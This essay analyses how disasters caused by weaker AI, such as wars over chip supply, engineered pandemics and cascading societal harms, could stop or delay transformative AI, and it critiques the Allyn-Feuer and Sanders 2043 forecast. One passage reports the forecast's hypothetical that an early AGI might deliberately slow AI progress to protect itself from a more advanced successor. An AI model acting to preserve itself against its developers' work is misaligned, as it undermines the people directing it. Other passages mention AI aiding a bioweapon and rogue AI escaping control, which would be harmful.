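# Catastrophes caused by weaker AI that stop transformative AI being built

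## What counts as a catastrophe that stops transformative AI

Transformative AI is AI powerful enough to change the world about as much as farming or industry did. Most forecasts are about when it will arrive. It might never arrive, and one possible reason is a disaster that earlier, weaker AI systems helped cause.

One such catastrophe could begin with a small group of people who want to do enormous harm but lack the skill. Over some months, an AI system about as capable as those on sale today explains what they don't understand and catches their mistakes, and they release a disease that kills one person in eight. Ports and hospitals stop working, then factories, including the few that make the most advanced computer chips. Many of the engineers who knew how to run those factories are dead. When investigators discover the AI system's role, governments close the laboratories that train such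 systems, and no later generation lifts the ban. This scenario involves no loss of control over an AI cleverer than people, and no such AI is ever built.

### The bar, and the time before it

Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined transformative AI as AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or greater than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. Because applying that definition takes a lot of judgment, he added three descriptions, any one of which would probably suffice. In the first, AI can do everything human scientists do, unaided, to develop another technology that drives the transition. In the second, AI can do the tasks that in 2016 made up most full-time jobs, or over half of the world's wages, at about the cost of human workers. In the third, an AI-centred technology such as surveillance or autonomous weapons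 becomes the main driver of the transition. He meant the term to be looser than artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine able to do any intellectual task a person can. A system that greatly sped up a few sciences but was useless elsewhere might qualify as transformative.

*The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) compares four definitions of transformative AI, including Karnofsky's, and finds all four somewhat ambiguous because it is unclear what an advance "comparable to the industrial revolution" would look like. This ambiguity can make it hard to tell whether a disaster came before or after transformative AI. In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) use a much higher bar, which they call transformative AGI. It requires AI that can do nearly all economically and strategically valuable tasks at roughly human cost or less,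 and that is already at work on a large scale. Self-driving trucks on every road would fall short of it, and so would a superhuman machine too expensive for wide use. A higher bar takes longer to reach, which leaves more time for disasters to happen first.

Pre-transformative AI means any system that exists before AI becomes transformative, including today's systems. The dangerous window runs from when AI can first help cause a catastrophe until transformative AI arrives. The argument in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) implies that the window is already open. They propose that already documented effects of AI on the balance of power between states and on the reliability of information magnify older dangers, even without AGI. They call such an influence a risk factor, meaning something that makes a catastrophe more likely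 or weakens the response to it, but need not be a catastrophe itself. A war between great powers is the usual example. Their paper traces causal paths without estimating how probable they are, so it helps show whether the window is open but gives little evidence of how dangerous it is. In *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023) thought that AI was not yet advanced enough to contribute to every danger on their list. The window quite possibly opens at different times for different disasters.

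### Stopping, delaying and merely harming

A stopping catastrophe is a disaster after which nobody ever builds transformative AI. A derailment is any event that delays transformative AI past a forecast's deadline, whether or not anyone builds it later. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders wrote for an essay contest with a deadline of 2043, and they thought that if transformative AGI came by then, it would most likely come in the last five years or so. A delay of a few years could therefore push it past the deadline, so they count even a severe economic depression as a possible derailment. A depression is hardly a stopping catastrophe, though, and it might not count as a derailment either for a forecast that runs to 2100.

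MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports that experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks more than a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes. More than a million deaths, or more than $100 billion in damage, was enough to count as catastrophic. Covid-19 passed both thresholds, and AI research continued. A disaster that ended AI development would have to be far larger or change people's minds far more.

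The hazard of such an event is the chance per year that it happens, given that it has not happened yet. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders cite an estimate of about 1% a year for a pandemic like the influenza of 1918. Over twenty years that comes to about 18%, slightly less than twenty times 1%, because each year's chance applies only if no such pandemic has happened yet.

### Why a date forecast needs room for "never"

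Most expert surveys have deliberately set disasters aside. In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) asked 170 respondents in 2012 and 2013 for the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of a machine that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. They told respondents to assume that science would continue "without major negative disruption". Respondents could also answer "never", and 1.2% did so for the 10% chance, 4.1% for the 50% chance and 16.5% for the 90% chance. Müller and Bostrom left those answers out of the averages. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a larger survey that made the same assumption but set a higher standard, machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It gives a 50% chance of such machines by 2047.

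Asking respondents to suppose that no disaster will happen is reasonable if the aim is to learn how hard the technology is to build, but the resulting date of 2047 is not a forecast that accounts for disasters. The "never" answers don't account for them either, since respondents had agreed to suppose there would be none. Most of those who chose "never" presumably doubted that anyone could build the technology. The same presumably applies to a 2006 conference poll, reprinted by Müller and Bostrom, in which 50 of 123 participants answered that machines would never simulate every aspect of human intelligence.

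A better-designed example comes from LEAP, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which repeatedly surveys AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts in tournaments). The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and a median date of 2050 if that happened. The survey defines AGI as AI that outdoes a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. This is again a different threshold from transformative AI. Multiplying the two medians gives roughly a 40% chance by 2050. The date with even odds overall is between 2050 and 2065, the year by which experts put the chance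 at 75% if the panel does agree before 2100.

The remaining 20% includes worlds in which AGI comes in 2110 and worlds in which it never comes. Medical statisticians distinguish these two kinds of case. Donoghoe and Gebski (2017), in *The importance of censoring in competing risks analysis of the subdistribution hazard*, describe a study of time to relapse in 35 patients who received stem-cell transplants for a blood cancer. Patients who are alive and free of the disease when the study closes are censored, since they may still relapse later. Death from the transplant is a competing event because it makes relapse impossible. Donoghoe and Gebski also count events that fundamentally change the probability of relapse as competing events.

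In symbols, let T be the time of whichever event comes first and let δ record its type, with δ = 1 for the event of interest. The chance that the event of interest has come first by time t is

F(t) = Pr(T ≤ t, δ = 1).

If competing events have any chance of coming first, F(t) never reaches 100%. We can treat the patients who died first as having a relapse date of infinity. A date forecast for transformative AI should also level off below 100%. Extending its horizon from 2100 to 2200 adds the worlds where progress was slow, but not those where a stopping catastrophe came first.

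A disaster can prevent transformative AI from being built, but transformative AI does not prevent disasters in the same sense. They can still happen after it arrives, when it is too late for them to stop it. *Competing risks data in clinical oncology* calls this kind of relation semi-competing, as when death prevents a later infection but infection does not prevent death in the same sense. Donoghoe and Gebski warn that, without strong assumptions, data on which event came first cannot show whether the processes behind the two events are independent. This is a bigger problem for AI than for medicine, because doctors have many patients to study and AI development happens only once. The suspicion that AI progress drives both events therefore has to rest on argument about causes.

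### How AI contributes, and how a disaster stops it

AI can contribute to a stopping catastrophe when people misuse it to do harm, when a system that relies on it fails, such as a power grid or a military warning network, or when it provokes or worsens conflict. This division is common in the literature. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen separate misuse and accidents from structural risks, in which AI changes its surroundings in harmful ways, for instance by setting off an arms race. Hendrycks and colleagues use much the same three categories, though their accidents happen mainly inside the organisations that develop and deploy AI, and they add a fourth for "rogue" AI that escapes human control.

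In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), LEAP panellists asked about the source of a major harm event most often named cyberattacks and errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, followed by military systems. Deliberate weaponisation ranked lower, although misuse tends to dominate discussion. The ranking covers events with fifty or more deaths, and the very largest disasters may have different causes.

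A disaster can stop AI development by destroying what it depends on or by turning people against AI. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders write that a war could destroy data centres, power stations, chip factories, the only sites that make some of the machines used in those factories, and the shipping that connects them. A war could also kill, conscript or scatter the thousands of AI experts who live around San Francisco and London. A severe pandemic would not destroy buildings, but it could kill researchers, close borders and sharply reduce investment.

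As examples of refusal, they list technologies that people invented and then abandoned or held back, including biological weapons, human cloning, the editing of inheritable human genes and, since the 1970s, nuclear power. Most of these were held back rather than abandoned. Countries still run nuclear power stations, for example, so the list is better evidence that fear can slow a technology than that it can end one. The median LEAP expert gives a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU will restrict the first public release of some AI system on safety grounds by 2030, but restricting one product would fall far short of giving up AI.

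### Border cases

A takeover by transformative AI does not count, because transformative AI has already been built by then. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders apply the same rule when they say that a pandemic released by transformative AGI cannot, "by definition", delay its arrival. Takeover also does not look like a danger from present systems. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports the 2026 International AI Safety Report's finding that today's AI is not capable of making humanity lose control. If a weaker system does great damage that nobody asked for, that falls under the failure of systems, and it counts if the damage is severe enough to end development.

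A war over AI counts even if no AI system acts in it. Suppose one country attacks another's chip factories because it fears the AI its rival is about to build. That war would not have happened without AI progress. The forecasting group Samotsvety (2024), in notes on its table of risks, was unsure whether wars caused by AI belonged in the AI row.

Disasters in which AI played a minor part are harder to classify. For example, a state that would probably have built a biological weapon anyway might finish it a few months sooner with an AI assistant. Some LEAP panellists argued that AI is becoming so entangled with every path to catastrophe that an AI-free disaster is hard to imagine, while others thought the dangers that do not involve AI were substantial. How such cases are classified greatly affects the estimates. The median expert attributed about two-thirds of all global catastrophic risk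 this century to AI if progress is rapid, and about 30% if it is slow. Forecasters can avoid much of this argument by estimating how much AI raises the yearly hazard. The assistant in the example then counts for a little, which seems right.

### A likely link in an unlikely chain

Forecasts of AI disasters are often mistaken for forecasts of a catastrophe that stops transformative AI, though they cover only one step toward it. The median LEAP expert put the chance of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050 at 62%, and the median superforecaster put it at 70%. For an AI-related catastrophe by 2050 that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years, the experts' figure was 1% if AI progress is slow and 5% if it is rapid. Even the 5% is not the chance of a catastrophe that stops transformative AI, because as many as nine-tenths of humanity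 could survive, and they might well rebuild and continue developing AI. The 5% may well also include disasters that come after transformative AI, since in the panel's rapid scenario AI matches or surpasses the best people at both cognitive and physical tasks.

The probability that a disaster caused by weaker AI stops transformative AI is the product of the probabilities of each step. For illustration, suppose there is a 60% chance of some serious AI-driven harm, a 5% chance that it grows into a disaster killing a tenth of humanity, and a 10% chance that a disaster of that size ends AI development for good. The overall probability is then 0.3%. Estimates of 20% and 50% for the last two steps, neither of which is outlandish, would give 6%, twenty times as much.

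Most of the disagreement about how much these catastrophes matter is about four quantities: how much AI increases each hazard, how long the dangerous period lasts, how often a disaster would permanently stop AI development, and how much AI protects against these hazards.

The rise in hazard differs from one kind of disaster to another, and a tiny hazard may stay tiny even after a large rise. The time left before transformative AI arrives can matter just as much. An extra hazard of 1% a year adds up to about 5% over five years and 26% over thirty, so someone who expects transformative AI soon has reason to worry less about an interruption, even if the intervening years are unusually dangerous. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, whose ten-factor forecast allows for several kinds of derailment, likewise say that readers who expect transformative AGI within five or ten years may want to cut their derailment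 estimates substantially.

There is very little evidence about how often a disaster would permanently end AI development. The LEAP questions on catastrophe cover deaths and financial damage but not the effect on later AI research, and no disaster has ever permanently closed a worldwide industry.

Weaker AI could lower the overall risk of catastrophe if it protects against more danger than it creates. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen acknowledge that AI could do much to reduce existential risks, but leave those benefits out as beyond the aims of their paper. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders do weigh them, and expect AI progress to lower the danger from natural pandemics by speeding up countermeasures, but to raise the danger from engineered ones.

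## The view that AI progress makes its own derailment more likely

If AI progress makes war and engineered disease more likely, then the work that brings transformative AI closer also raises the chance that a catastrophe interrupts that work. The danger may well be highest shortly before transformative AI is built, when rivals can see that it is close and the existing AI tools are at their most powerful.

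Allyn-Feuer and Sanders built this idea into a numerical forecast in 2023, which they entered in an essay contest run by Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation. The contest's judges had put the chance of AGI by 2043 at between about 10% and 45%. Both entrants worked on AI, Allyn-Feuer as a director of AI products at the drug company GSK and Sanders as a research engineer at OpenAI. They thought AGI was likely in the long run, but they put the chance of transformative AGI by 2043 at 0.4%.

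### Ten conditions

They listed ten conditions necessary for transformative AGI to arrive by 2043. Each percentage below is the chance of meeting that condition if all the conditions above it have been met.

| Condition | Chance |
|---|---|
| People invent the algorithms | 60% |
| AI systems learn tasks faster than humans do | 40% |
| The equivalent of one human worker costs less than $25 an hour to run | 16% |
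| Cheap, capable robots exist in large numbers | 60% |
| Production of chips and electricity grows massively | 46% |
| Human regulation does not derail progress | 70% |
| Early AGIs do not delay progress | 90% |
| War does not derail progress | 70% |
| Pandemics do not derail progress | 90% |
| A severe depression does not derail progress | 95% |

The five technical conditions have a combined probability of about 1%. The chance of avoiding all five possible derailments is about 38%, and the chance of avoiding just war, pandemics and depression is about 60% (0.70 × 0.90 × 0.95). On these figures, those three disasters would derail about two in five of the futures otherwise on course for transformative AI.

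Events this rare can together reach a probability of two in five. The chance that at least one of five once-a-century events happens within twenty years is about 63%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders also expect transformative AGI late in the period, so even a short delay could push it past the deadline.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimate the chance of each disaster in a world that already has superb algorithms and very cheap chips, rather than in today's world. They do this to avoid a mistake they suspect lies behind Nate Silver's 2015 forecast that Donald Trump had a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver imagined six stages and gave Trump an even chance at each, but a candidate who has survived five stages is probably stronger than those odds assumed, so his chance at the sixth is better than even. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders judge that regulation, war and engineered pandemics are all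 more likely to disrupt progress in the more advanced world than in ours, and natural pandemics less likely.

### War

They estimate that if the world is on course for transformative AGI, there is a 40% chance of a severe war by 2042, and a 75% chance that such a war would delay transformative AGI past the deadline. Multiplying the two gives a 30% chance that war causes such a delay, so the table lists a 70% chance that it doesn't.

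They expect AI progress to provoke war mainly because it would threaten countries that fall behind. They ask the reader to imagine leading Russia as an American company gets close to AGI. Russia's exports might soon be worthless, its army outclassed and its workers unemployed, and it could hardly count on the United States to share the proceeds. Russia might have only a short time in which an attack could still change the outcome. A nuclear, conventional, cyber or economic attack could delay the work by years. They add that AI would make weapons more capable and might upset balances of power that now keep the peace.

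Most of the 40%, however, comes from a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. Taiwan made 92% of the world's leading-edge chips in 2019, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactured all the advanced AI chips that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders list. Even a quick and bloodless invasion would probably stop the supply. TSMC's chair, Mark Liu, has said that its factories could not operate after an invasion, because they depend on constant contact with foreign suppliers of materials, spare parts and software. Staff or soldiers might sabotage the factories, or foreign firms might disable the machines' software. Samsung and Intel could take over some of the work, but Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expect them to have no spare capacity, and it takes years to adapt a chip design to another manufacturer's process and bring a new factory to full production.

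Allyn-Feuer and Sanders relied on other forecasters for the probability of war. In 2021 six superforecasters gave a median of 14% for a conflict between China and Taiwan with at least a hundred deaths within five years, or 36% over fifteen years if the risk stays constant. A looser extrapolation from surveys of international relations scholars gave 71%. Forecasts of a world war or a war between great powers by mid-century ranged from about 20% to 45%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders leaned towards lower figures, perhaps 30% for Taiwan and 10% for a global war, then raised them because of AI.

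They call that upward adjustment substantial, but it can't have been very large. Risks of 30% and 10% combine to between 30% and 40%, depending on how much they overlap. So AI progress accounts for at most ten of the forty percentage points, and possibly none. Most of the war risk in this forecast would exist without AI progress, and a war would derail AI because AI depends so heavily on one island.

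The 75% allows for wars that stay limited and for wars that begin when transformative AGI is almost finished.

### Engineered pandemics

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders base their estimate for engineered pandemics on three older forecasts. Respondents to a 2008 survey on global catastrophic risks gave a 10% chance that an engineered pandemic would kill more than a billion people by 2100, or about 2.3% by 2042 if the risk is the same every year. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, Sanders's team of about thirty superforecasters and subject specialists gave a median 3% chance that an engineered pandemic would kill at least 1% of humanity by 2050, or about 2% by 2042. The philosopher Toby Ord gave a 3% chance that an engineered pandemic would destroy humanity or its prospects within a century, or 0.6% over twenty years. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders assumed that a pandemic bad enough to derail AI is ten times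 as likely as the catastrophe Ord described, which gives 6%.

The three forecasts together suggest a range of 2% to 6%. Some of these pandemics might come only after transformative AGI, too late to delay it, which suggests a lower range of 1% to 3%. But better biotechnology and AI will spread, which suggests a higher range of 4% to 12%. The paper's final estimate is 5%, a compromise between these two ranges.

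The second consideration is the only link between AI progress and engineered disease in this forecast, and it doubles the risk. The forecast gives no derivation for the factor of two. A factor of 1.2 or ten would fit the reasoning equally well, and a factor of ten would raise the original range to 20% to 60%, making disease a bigger threat to the timetable than war. The starting figures may also already include some of the doubling, since people who forecast engineered pandemics decades ahead presumably expect the tools to improve.

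Allyn-Feuer and Sanders give natural pandemics the same 5% chance of causing derailment, although the chance of one as bad as the 1918 influenza is 18% over the period. They expect many of them to cause little delay, because a pandemic may be mild, vaccines may come quickly, AI may help develop them, and the lost time may not matter. Together, the two kinds of pandemic leave the 90% chance of no derailment shown in the table.

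### No factor measures AI-caused disasters

The condition called "AI-caused delay" covers early AGIs that deliberately slow progress or advise people to do so, not disasters that AI causes. An early AGI might recognize that further development is dangerous and warn its makers. It might also slow progress to protect itself, since a more advanced successor could be a threat to it. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders think this unlikely and give it a 10% chance.

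The 30% for regulation does not require a disaster either. They expect governments to act because machines that think and talk, and get cheaper every year, would make people fear for their jobs and safety and would worry the armed forces. People might also come to object to owning and deleting AGIs at will. The 5% for depression is not based on AI progress. They count one depression in American history that slowed technology, the Great Depression, when patent applications fell by more than 40%. One such event in two hundred years implies a 10% chance in twenty years, and they assume that half of such depressions would delay AI past the deadline.

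The table spreads the danger from weaker AI across several rows. By the paper's estimates, AI progress adds at most ten points to the chance of war, and three-quarters of that is 7.5%. If AI doubles the risk of an engineered pandemic, about half of the 5% is also due to AI. Together, these give at most a roughly 10% chance that a disaster AI progress helped cause delays transformative AGI past 2043. The total may be too low, because the table has no row for cyberattacks on infrastructure or for failures of the systems that run it.

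Even that 10% is a chance of missing a deadline, so a war that closed TSMC's factories for six years would count in full, although AI development would resume afterwards. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders put the chance of transformative AGI by 2100 at about 41%, partly because there would be time to recover.

### The dispute over multiplying

Critics of the forecast have said that multiplying ten probabilities could make almost anything look improbable, including things that have happened. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders accept that the multiplication tends to give a small result, but they defend the steps, which they say are general enough to cover many routes to transformative AGI. Most of the dispute is about whether the percentages really are conditional on one another.

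Disasters tend to occur together. The First World War contributed to the Great Depression, which contributed to the Second World War, so a forecaster who multiplies in a separate probability for each may be counting one chain of events three times. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders reply that the past century's worst wars, pandemics and recessions look fairly independent to them, and that they tried to estimate each risk assuming the others had not happened. If they succeeded, multiplying the probabilities is correct even if the disasters are closely related, but they probably didn't succeed entirely. Their 10% for depressions comes from a simple historical rate, and they list a depression as one way a pandemic delays AI, so a pandemic that caused a depression would count under both headings.

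The error is limited, though. If every pandemic and depression that would have derailed AI coincided with a war that derailed it anyway, the chance of avoiding derailment would be 70%, the same as for war alone. On these estimates, the true figure therefore lies between 60% and 70%. Even with complete overlap, a forecast that ignored disasters would leave out a 30% chance of derailment.

A more damaging criticism concerns Taiwan. The condition just before the derailments requires chip production to grow massively, and a world that has met it has probably built many factories outside Taiwan, so an invasion would do much less harm. Sanders called this a great criticism and conceded that the estimate may lean too heavily on where factories stand today. If the chance that a severe war delays AI past the deadline were 50% instead of 75%, the chance of avoiding derailment by war would be 80%, and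 the chance of avoiding it by all three kinds of disaster would be about 68%. Critics made a similar point about regulation. Strict rules would also have slowed progress on algorithms and chips, so a world that has the required algorithms and chips has probably avoided strict rules.

Critics also asked when the derailments are supposed to happen. If a world has only a 1% chance of meeting the five technical conditions by 2043, a world that does meet them probably does so just before the deadline. If derailments could happen only after that, war or a pandemic would have almost no time to intervene, and a 62% chance of derailment would make no sense. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders reply that the list is in logical, not chronological, order. The derailment figures apply to worlds that would otherwise have reached transformative AGI, and the derailment can come in any year.

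This reply is sound, but it fits poorly with their reasons for raising the risk. Russia has a motive to attack only once AGI exists or is visibly close, which they think would most likely be late in the period. They answer that AGI that is too expensive or too uneven to be transformative would come quite some time earlier. That is plausible, but they don't say how many dangerous years there would be, and the number greatly affects the total risk. Suppose the yearly chance of a severe war is 1%, and AI progress triples it. If the tripling lasts all twenty years, the chance of war over the period is about 46%. If it lasts only for the last five, the chance is about 26%, compared with 18% without any tripling. The problem is less serious for engineered pandemics, because an AI system could help a malicious biologist long before any government feared AGI.

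The table also lists events that could slow AI but none that could speed it up. A race between states, a surge of investment, a scientific breakthrough by an expensive early AGI or even a war might do so. One critic gave three such events a 5% chance each of bringing transformative AGI before 2043 in a world that was not on course for it. The chance of at least one doing so is then 14%, which raises the whole forecast from 0.4% to about 14%. With 1% for each event, the forecast still rises to about 3%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders agreed that they had set aside no probability for these events, and that anyone who did would get much higher numbers. This omission is probably the best reason to distrust the headline figure, but it doesn't affect the derailment estimates, which apply to worlds already on course for transformative AGI.

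### What has changed since 2023

Several of the technical assumptions are now out of date. The 60% estimate for algorithms reflected a view that nobody yet knew how to build AGI and that progress might stay slow. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of task, in a skilled human's working time, that a system completes half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put GPT-4, the leading model when Allyn-Feuer and Sanders wrote, at about three and a half minutes. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at sixteen hours or more. These tasks are done on a computer, so the results are little guide to nursing or plumbing, but they make 60% look low.

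They also doubted that AI short of transformative AGI would speed up AI research much. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, reported in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026. This is evidence against their doubt but doesn't refute it, because the figure is Anthropic's own and writing code is only part of research.

Raising money has also turned out to be easier than they expected. They feared that a single company might find it "wildly difficult" to raise $100 billion for an uncertain venture. Tom's Hardware reported in 2026 that Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon planned to spend about $725 billion on capital projects that year, an average of more than $180 billion each. Not all of that spending is for AI, and none of it is a single bet on AGI, but companies can clearly raise sums of this size.

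Other assumptions have not failed as clearly. The 16% figure for running costs rests on an estimate of how much computation the human brain performs and on physical limits to chip efficiency, neither of which depends on how well chatbots write software. Cheap robots that can do most physical work still do not exist.

Correcting the software assumptions doesn't change the disaster factors, because Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated those from separate evidence, such as forecasts about Taiwan and the historical frequency of pandemics. Raising both software conditions to 100% lifts the forecast only to about 1.7%, and raising all five technical conditions to 100% lifts it to 38%, where the derailment estimates keep it from going higher. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders meant those estimates for a world in which AI is advancing quickly, and the real world looks more like that now than it did in 2023.

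Faster progress does leave less time for a disaster to happen first. A 40% chance of severe war over twenty years is about 2.5% a year, or 23% over ten years. If the work was nearly done when a war began in 2030, there would also be more than a decade to recover before the deadline. Both points support their advice that readers who expect transformative AGI soon should lower the derailment figures. But if fear of AI drives the risk of war, the reduction should be smaller than this arithmetic implies, because faster progress would give rivals more cause for alarm in each of those ten years.

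### Present AI as a risk factor

In the 2043 forecast, much of the link between AI progress and derailment applies only once AGI is in sight. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen argue for a connection between catastrophe and AI that already existed when they wrote in 2022, so their argument doesn't depend on AGI being in sight.

They think rivalry between states would affect the risk of nuclear war more than any other danger. Tension grows if governments believe they are in an AI arms race, and a nuclear first strike becomes more likely if the race becomes military. AI that makes a state better at protecting its own secrets, or at stealing its rival's, could have the same effect. They are persuaded by the arguments that AI and other new techniques favour attackers over defenders in cyberspace, though they note that this is still disputed.

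They describe how AI could make pandemics harder to control. Quarantine, masks and vaccination work only if the public cooperates, and social media algorithms help false claims spread, as they did during Covid-19. If a more dangerous virus emerged, the public would already be distrustful. They also think that powerful AI might help malicious people design pathogens, which they admit is speculative, and that rivalry might push some states towards biological weapons. The treaty that bans such weapons had an annual budget of only $1.4 million.

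On this view, social media also divides voters, who then elect representatives who refuse to compromise and so can't pass laws against any serious danger. An arms race takes up attention and money that governments could spend on preventing catastrophes.

These are reasonable grounds for thinking that present AI makes some disasters more likely, or makes the response to them worse. But several of these paths would encourage AI development rather than stop it. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen follow Ord in counting as existential any catastrophe that destroys humanity's long-term potential, including a permanent worldwide dictatorship that relies on AI surveillance. Such a regime would have strong reasons to keep improving its AI. An arms race also makes governments spend more on AI research, at least until it turns into a war. The path through climate change, in which AI models use energy and social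 media spreads misinformation, would take decades to cause its worst damage and might well be too slow to stop transformative AI from being built.

That leaves nuclear war and pandemics, where the paper's argument is that AI makes the disaster more likely. Neither would necessarily end AI development. A pandemic that killed more people because the public refused vaccines might close chip factories for years, but the survivors could still start again. The paper's causal paths explain how such disasters could happen, not whether they would stop AI development.

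### Harms that accumulate

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) comes closer to an answer because it considers a collapse from which civilisation does not recover. Most writing on AI and human extinction imagines what Kasirzadeh calls a decisive catastrophe, in which a highly advanced system suddenly destroys humanity or permanently cripples it. Kasirzadeh contrasts this with an accumulative hypothesis, in which AI causes many smaller harms that gradually weaken the systems a society depends on "until a triggering event causes unrecoverable collapse".

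The familiar, smaller harms of AI include propaganda, manipulation, leaks of private data, cybercrime, discrimination against minorities, unemployment and mass surveillance by governments. Each harm is local and recoverable, but Kasirzadeh argues that they interact. For example, propaganda weakens trust in elections, and a government that few people trust finds it harder to respond when a cyberattack or a wave of unemployment damages the economy. Once institutions, markets and trust are all fragile, a modest shock to one can spread to the others, and each failure makes the next one worse. Even a shock unrelated to AI could be enough, such as a pandemic or a banking crisis that an earlier generation would have survived.

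Allyn-Feuer and Sanders raise their estimate of the chance that a war or pandemic happens. Kasirzadeh's argument implies that this chance may stay the same while the damage gets worse, because a weaker society is more likely to collapse after a shock. Suppose that a serious shock happens about once every twenty years, and that one in a thousand causes permanent collapse. If twenty years of AI-driven damage raised that to one in fifty, the risk of permanent collapse would be twenty times as great, even though wars and pandemics were no more frequent. A forecast based only on the frequency of disasters would miss this increase.

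If such a collapse happened, AI development would almost certainly stop. But this follows from the word "unrecoverable" in the hypothesis, so the hypothesis cannot be used as evidence that development would stop. Kasirzadeh describes how collapse could happen, but leaves estimates of its probability to other work and does not try to locate the critical thresholds.

AI research continued through Covid-19 even though social media was already full of misinformation and chips were scarce. That is evidence against the idea that societies had become fragile by 2020, but it is weaker evidence about a society that has lived with much more capable AI for another ten or fifteen years.

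Gradual decline might also slow AI long before it caused a collapse. Investors put less money into long projects in unstable countries, and chip factories cost billions and take years to build. Slower progress would delay transformative AI and might give societies time to recover from the harm AI was causing. Alternatively, weak governments might fail to regulate AI companies, and transformative AI might arrive sooner. Kasirzadeh's hypothesis is compatible with both outcomes, as well as with collapse.

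## The view that transformative AI would arrive anyway

A person can accept that AI progress makes war and engineered disease more likely and still expect transformative AI to arrive. It may arrive before a disaster happens. A disaster may also delay its development without ending it, and AI may protect people from the dangers it helps create. These arguments are independent, so each needs its own test.

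### How short the wait is

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders acknowledge that a short wait for transformative AI is a reason to lower the derailment estimates. How much to lower them depends on when it arrives, and forecasters' dates differ by more than twenty years.

*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) lists dates for the arrival of transformative AI from several sources. The earliest is 2027, from a 2025 scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In April 2026, the median forecast on Metaculus, a website that pools predictions, was 2032. Ajeya Cotra, who estimated how much computing power transformative AI would need, arrived at 2040. The large survey of AI researchers gave 2047, and LEAP's experts gave 2050. The sources use different thresholds for transformative AI, so the dates are only roughly comparable.

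The disaster estimates in the 2043 forecast imply about a 2.5% chance each year that a war, pandemic or depression seriously interrupts AI development. The table applies that rate from the end of 2026 to each date.

| Source | Arrival date | Chance of a serious interruption first |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo and colleagues | 2027 | 3% |
| Metaculus | 2032 | 14% |
| Cotra | 2040 | 30% |
| Survey of AI researchers | 2047 | 42% |
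| LEAP experts | 2050 | 46% |

The expected wait for transformative AI has become much shorter on some measures. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, quoted a Metaculus median of 2041. Assuming that this forecast and the later one are for the same question, the expected wait fell from nineteen years to six in less than four years. At a 2.5% annual risk of interruption, that lowers the chance of an interruption during the wait from 38% to 14%.

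Some of these dates, including the survey's, assume undisturbed progress, and Cotra's method concerns computing power, not wars or epidemics. Dates that assume undisturbed progress are the right ones for estimating exposure to disasters, because they show how long the world would have to avoid them. The LEAP date is less suitable because it leaves out every wait that lasts beyond 2100.

An early median date for transformative AI can also leave a large chance of a long wait. Someone who thinks waits of six and forty years are equally likely should put the probability of an interruption at about 39%, compared with 14% if the wait were certain to be six years. The short-window argument therefore requires confidence that transformative AI is near, which an early median alone does not provide.

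The wait may also last longer than the dates suggest if powerful AI takes years to change the economy. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, reports the AI Futures Project's estimate that, at full speed, AI would need about a year and a half to go from fully automating software engineering to outperforming top experts at virtually every cognitive task. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expect a slower transition. Steam engines made it cheaper to mine the coal that powered them, yet growth in Britain's income per person never exceeded 1% a year in the 1700s. Factory owners first used electricity only to replace steam-powered drives, and later redesigned their factories around it. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders also expect early AGI to be expensive and unreliable, and they think AI research is limited more by money than by a shortage of clever workers.

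These precedents are good evidence that businesses adopt new tools slowly. They are weaker evidence about a technology that can do much of the research on its own successor, which steam engines could not do. If adoption is still slow, AI that could help a terrorist or alarm a rival state could exist for many years before AI transforms the economy.

A shorter wait also helps only with dangers that build up over time. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished state risk from step risk. State risk builds up for as long as the world stays in a dangerous condition, such as countries keeping nuclear weapons. Step risk comes with a particular advance, however long people wait before making it. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026) gives the example of a patient with heart disease, for whom each month without an operation adds a small risk of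 death, while the operation carries one larger risk whenever it takes place.

The risk of war probably includes both a yearly risk and a one-off risk tied to AGI. An invasion of Taiwan could happen in any year, whereas an attack by a rival that fears imminent AGI would come as AGI approached, whether in 2030 or 2045. Suppose the 40% chance of severe war in the 2043 forecast combined a yearly risk of 2% with a one-off 10% risk of attack by an alarmed rival. Shortening the wait for AGI from twenty years to five would then lower the total to 19%. If the whole 40% were yearly risk, the same change would lower it to 12%.

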